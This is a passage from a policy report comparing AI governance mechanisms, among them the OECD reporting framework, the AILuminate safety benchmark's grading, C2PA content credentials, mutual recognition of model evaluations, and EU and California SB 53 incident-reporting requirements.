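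Companies told Bogen and colleagues that filling in the form helped them find gaps and settle who was responsible for what, and business customers can read the answers before choosing a supplier. The form works less well for comparing companies, and some companies may prefer that. Participants objected when researchers at the University of Tokyo suggested ranking the reports.

The OECD released a second version on 28 May 2026. According to OECD (2026), it is simpler, covers AI agents, and has separate questions for model developers, application developers and deployers, which should make answers easier to compare. More than 50 organisations pledged to use it, but fewer than half had a new report on the list by 19 November. Amazon and Mistral were among those without one.

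The new version is also supposed to support interoperability with other frameworks, but the OECD's disclaimer states that taking part doesn't amount to "compliance with, or equivalence to, other frameworks". A company that has answered every question must still write all the reports that the EU and California require of it. EU law may have done more than the form to align companies' practices. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’*, found that the first reports emphasised EU legislation as an influence on how companies govern AI.

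### A shared test: AILuminate

A shared test removes one weakness of voluntary frameworks, because the tester produces the evidence and the company can't choose its own wording. AILuminate, the MLCommons benchmark for dangerous answers, is the most developed public example. Ghosh, Frase and colleagues (2025) present it in *AILuminate* as the first comprehensive industry-standard benchmark for the risks of AI products.

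AILuminate's 12 hazard categories are violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, weapons of mass harm, suicide and self-harm, hate, defamation, privacy, intellectual property, sexual content, and specialised advice on subjects such as health and law. The benchmark has 24,000 prompts, according to LatticeFlow's *MLCommons / AILuminate*. Half are for practice, and MLCommons keeps the other half hidden so that developers can't train a model to pass.

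MLCommons gives a model the hidden prompts and uses other AI models, called evaluators, to label each answer as acceptable or not. The share of unacceptable answers determines the grade, mostly by comparison with a reference score that MLCommons derives from small open models. For its May 2025 grades, MLCommons (2025) stated that the models' makers had seen neither the prompts nor the evaluators.

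| Grade | Unacceptable answers | If the reference rate is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Under 0.1% of all answers | Under 0.1% |
| Very good | Less than half the reference rate | 0.1% to 1% |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference rate | 1% to 3% |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times the reference rate | 3% to 6% |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference rate | Over 6% |

A relative grade is easy for a buyer to understand, but it depends on the reference as well as the model. If MLCommons replaced the reference with one that gave unacceptable answers 1% of the time, a model that did so 0.8% of the time would drop from "very good" to "good" even though the model itself had not changed.

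The evaluators' mistakes matter most at the top of the scale. On a test of 12,000 hidden prompts, a model must give fewer than 12 unacceptable answers to earn "excellent". If the evaluators wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless answers, a perfect model would have about 60 answers flagged and miss the grade. Human reviewers could check the flagged answers, but they would also have to look for harmful answers that the evaluators missed.

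AILuminate's grades also cover a fairly narrow part of what regulators worry about. The benchmark tests how a chatbot answers single prompts and doesn't give the model tools or a network to attack, so the developer's model could be graded "very good" and still break into the German company.

Official acceptance of MLCommons' benchmarks is limited so far. MLCommons reports that two standards cite them as examples of standardised testing, and it is helping to write ISO/IEC 42119-8, a standard on what makes a good benchmark. Singapore's AI Verify Foundation was its partner for the French version of AILuminate, released in February 2025 (MLCommons (2025)). But citing a test as an example doesn't require anyone to run it or accept the result. Neither the EU code nor SB 53 names AILuminate.

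In February 2026 MLCommons announced an assurance programme to connect general standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 with measured performance. An auditor who now checks that a company tests its models could then also check how the models scored. MLCommons (2026) lists KPMG, which sells audits, and Google and Microsoft, which sell models, among the backers. They have the expertise to build such a programme, but also an interest in a test that their products and clients can pass.

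### Why file formats are easier

Technical interoperability is much further along. For example, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, publishes a format for content credentials, which are signed records attached to an image, video or other file. The record can include who made the file, which tools they used and whether AI was involved. Any compatible program can check the signature and detect whether someone has altered the file since it was signed.

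Two programs that follow the specification should get the same result from the same file, whereas two regulators may disagree about whether the same break-in is a "serious incident". The format achieves this consistency by leaving out harder questions, such as whether a picture is honest. A valid signature doesn't prove that it is, and a file without credentials may be genuine, since many websites remove them.

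A common data format for incident reports would let the AI Office's software read a file from California without anyone retyping it, but someone would still have to decide whether the incident belonged in the file.

### Mutual recognition

In mutual recognition, one body accepts another's test, audit or certificate and doesn't repeat the work. Suppose the British government's testers examine the developer's model for hacking ability after the break-in, and Japan's institute wants to rely on their result. It would need to know at least:

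- **which model they tested**, including the version, its tools, and whether the safety filters were on
- **how hard they tried**, since a weak attempt to draw out an ability can make a dangerous model look safe
- **what question they asked**, because a model can be safe by one country's threshold and over another's
- **who they were**, meaning their competence, their independence from the developer and their access to the model
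- **how old the result is**, since test results go out of date.

The British testers may not be free to share all this. The developer may have given them access under a confidentiality agreement, and details of a successful attack may be a national security matter. But without these details, the Japanese institute would be relying more on the British institute's reputation than on its evidence.

Government institutes have taken an earlier step by running tests together. In November 2024 the American and British institutes published a joint evaluation of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, followed in December by one of OpenAI's o1. An international network of institutes also completed a pilot that November, in which several members tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on subjects such as general knowledge and multilingual ability. The testers found that small differences in how they set up the same test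 could change the scores. None of these exercises committed a government to accept another's result in place of its own, and the pilot suggests that it would have been unwise to do so yet.

Certificates for management systems come closer to mutual recognition. Private firms, not ISO, audit companies against ISO/IEC 42001. According to CEPA, a think tank, a 2025 standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for these auditors, and in January 2026 Britain's national accreditation body approved the British Standards Institution under this system. Accreditation bodies in many countries have agreed to accept one another's approvals, so a certificate issued in London can be recognized in Tokyo.

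This works because all the auditors check against the same text and someone else checks the auditors. But the Japanese institute wants to know what a model can do, which an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't cover. Standards bodies are working on the missing part. OIML's *International Standards on AI* describes a draft standard, ISO/IEC 42007, on designing schemes to assess AI systems themselves. The draft was open for comment until 3 November 2026.

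SB 53 allows one-way recognition of federal rules on incident reporting. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting rules are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal rules instead, and California treats it as complying. If the developer breaks those rules, it also violates California law, even if they were only guidance.

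The clause is well designed because it sets a minimum standard, lets the state withdraw its recognition and doesn't make the developer report twice. But it covers only federal documents. If a patient had died in the German break-in, the developer would have sent the AI Office a longer report ten days before California's deadline and still had to file a separate one in California. Rules written by the labs' planned Standards Authority wouldn't qualify either, unless a federal agency adopted them.

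### Could one report serve everyone?

If a patient had died, both the EU and California would want a report. The developer could reuse much of it.

| Information | EU code | SB 53 | Can one text serve both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it happened | Start and end dates | Date | Yes |
| What happened | Chain of events | "Short and plain statement" | Yes, after shortening |
| Harm, victims and the model's role | Required | No separate field | Yes, within the statement |
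| The company's response and advice to authorities | Required | Not required | EU only |
| Root cause and related patterns, such as near misses | Required, in later reports if necessary | Not required | EU only |
| Why the incident meets the legal definition | No separate field | Required | California only |
| Whether it involved internal use of the model | No separate field | Required | California only |

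The developer would do best to write the EU report first, because it is due sooner and requires more information, and then add the two Californian items. The same text could serve as the notice to regulators and partners under the Partnership's guidance, which doesn't specify what the notice should contain. It could also go to a shared incident database with the names removed, as the Partnership recommends. It would not be useful for the G7 form, and the OECD tells companies not to include confidential information there.

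The EU would still require the developer to update its report at least every four weeks until the incident was resolved, and to submit a final report within 60 days of the resolution. California allows a developer that learns more to amend its report but doesn't require it.

Aligning the incident reporting forms is the easy part, and officials have been working on it. The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025) sets out 29 criteria for reports, which countries can adapt to their own laws. In September 2025 the European Commission's draft guidelines on incidents involving high-risk AI systems said that EU monitoring "seeks to align with the OECD framework wherever possible" (*Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025*). Those guidelines don't cover reports on general-purpose models, so the Commission issued a separate template for these in November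 2025, which follows the EU code (Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*).

Work continued in 2026, mostly as discussion. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) resulted from closed-door talks about which institutions are needed for serious incidents, and it builds on the OECD's work. California could take a more concrete step by extending its recognition clause to foreign reports, but this would require new legislation.

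Agreeing on what counts as an incident is harder, because the definitions reflect different aims. California's law focuses on catastrophe, so it doesn't cover a break-in that hurts no one. The EU's also covers harm to property and fundamental rights. Neither government has much reason to adopt the other's definition, but they could agree to count a wider category of incidents that includes near misses. Each could still require full reports only for the incidents it cares about.

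Another disagreement is over whether to make incident reports public. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on other safety-critical fields and argues that reporting can help an industry learn and hold companies accountable. These aims conflict. Engineers are franker when a report stays confidential, which is presumably why the EU code specifies that reporting an incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing. But customers and victims can't hold a company accountable for an incident they never hear about.

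Publishing totals is a reasonable compromise, and California's first yearly summary is due from January 2027. It would start to show how common serious incidents are, a question that, according to Smith, the Partnership's 2026 transparency report left open. Even if the AI Office published a European total, comparing it with California's would be risky, because the German break-in would count in the European total but probably not in California's.
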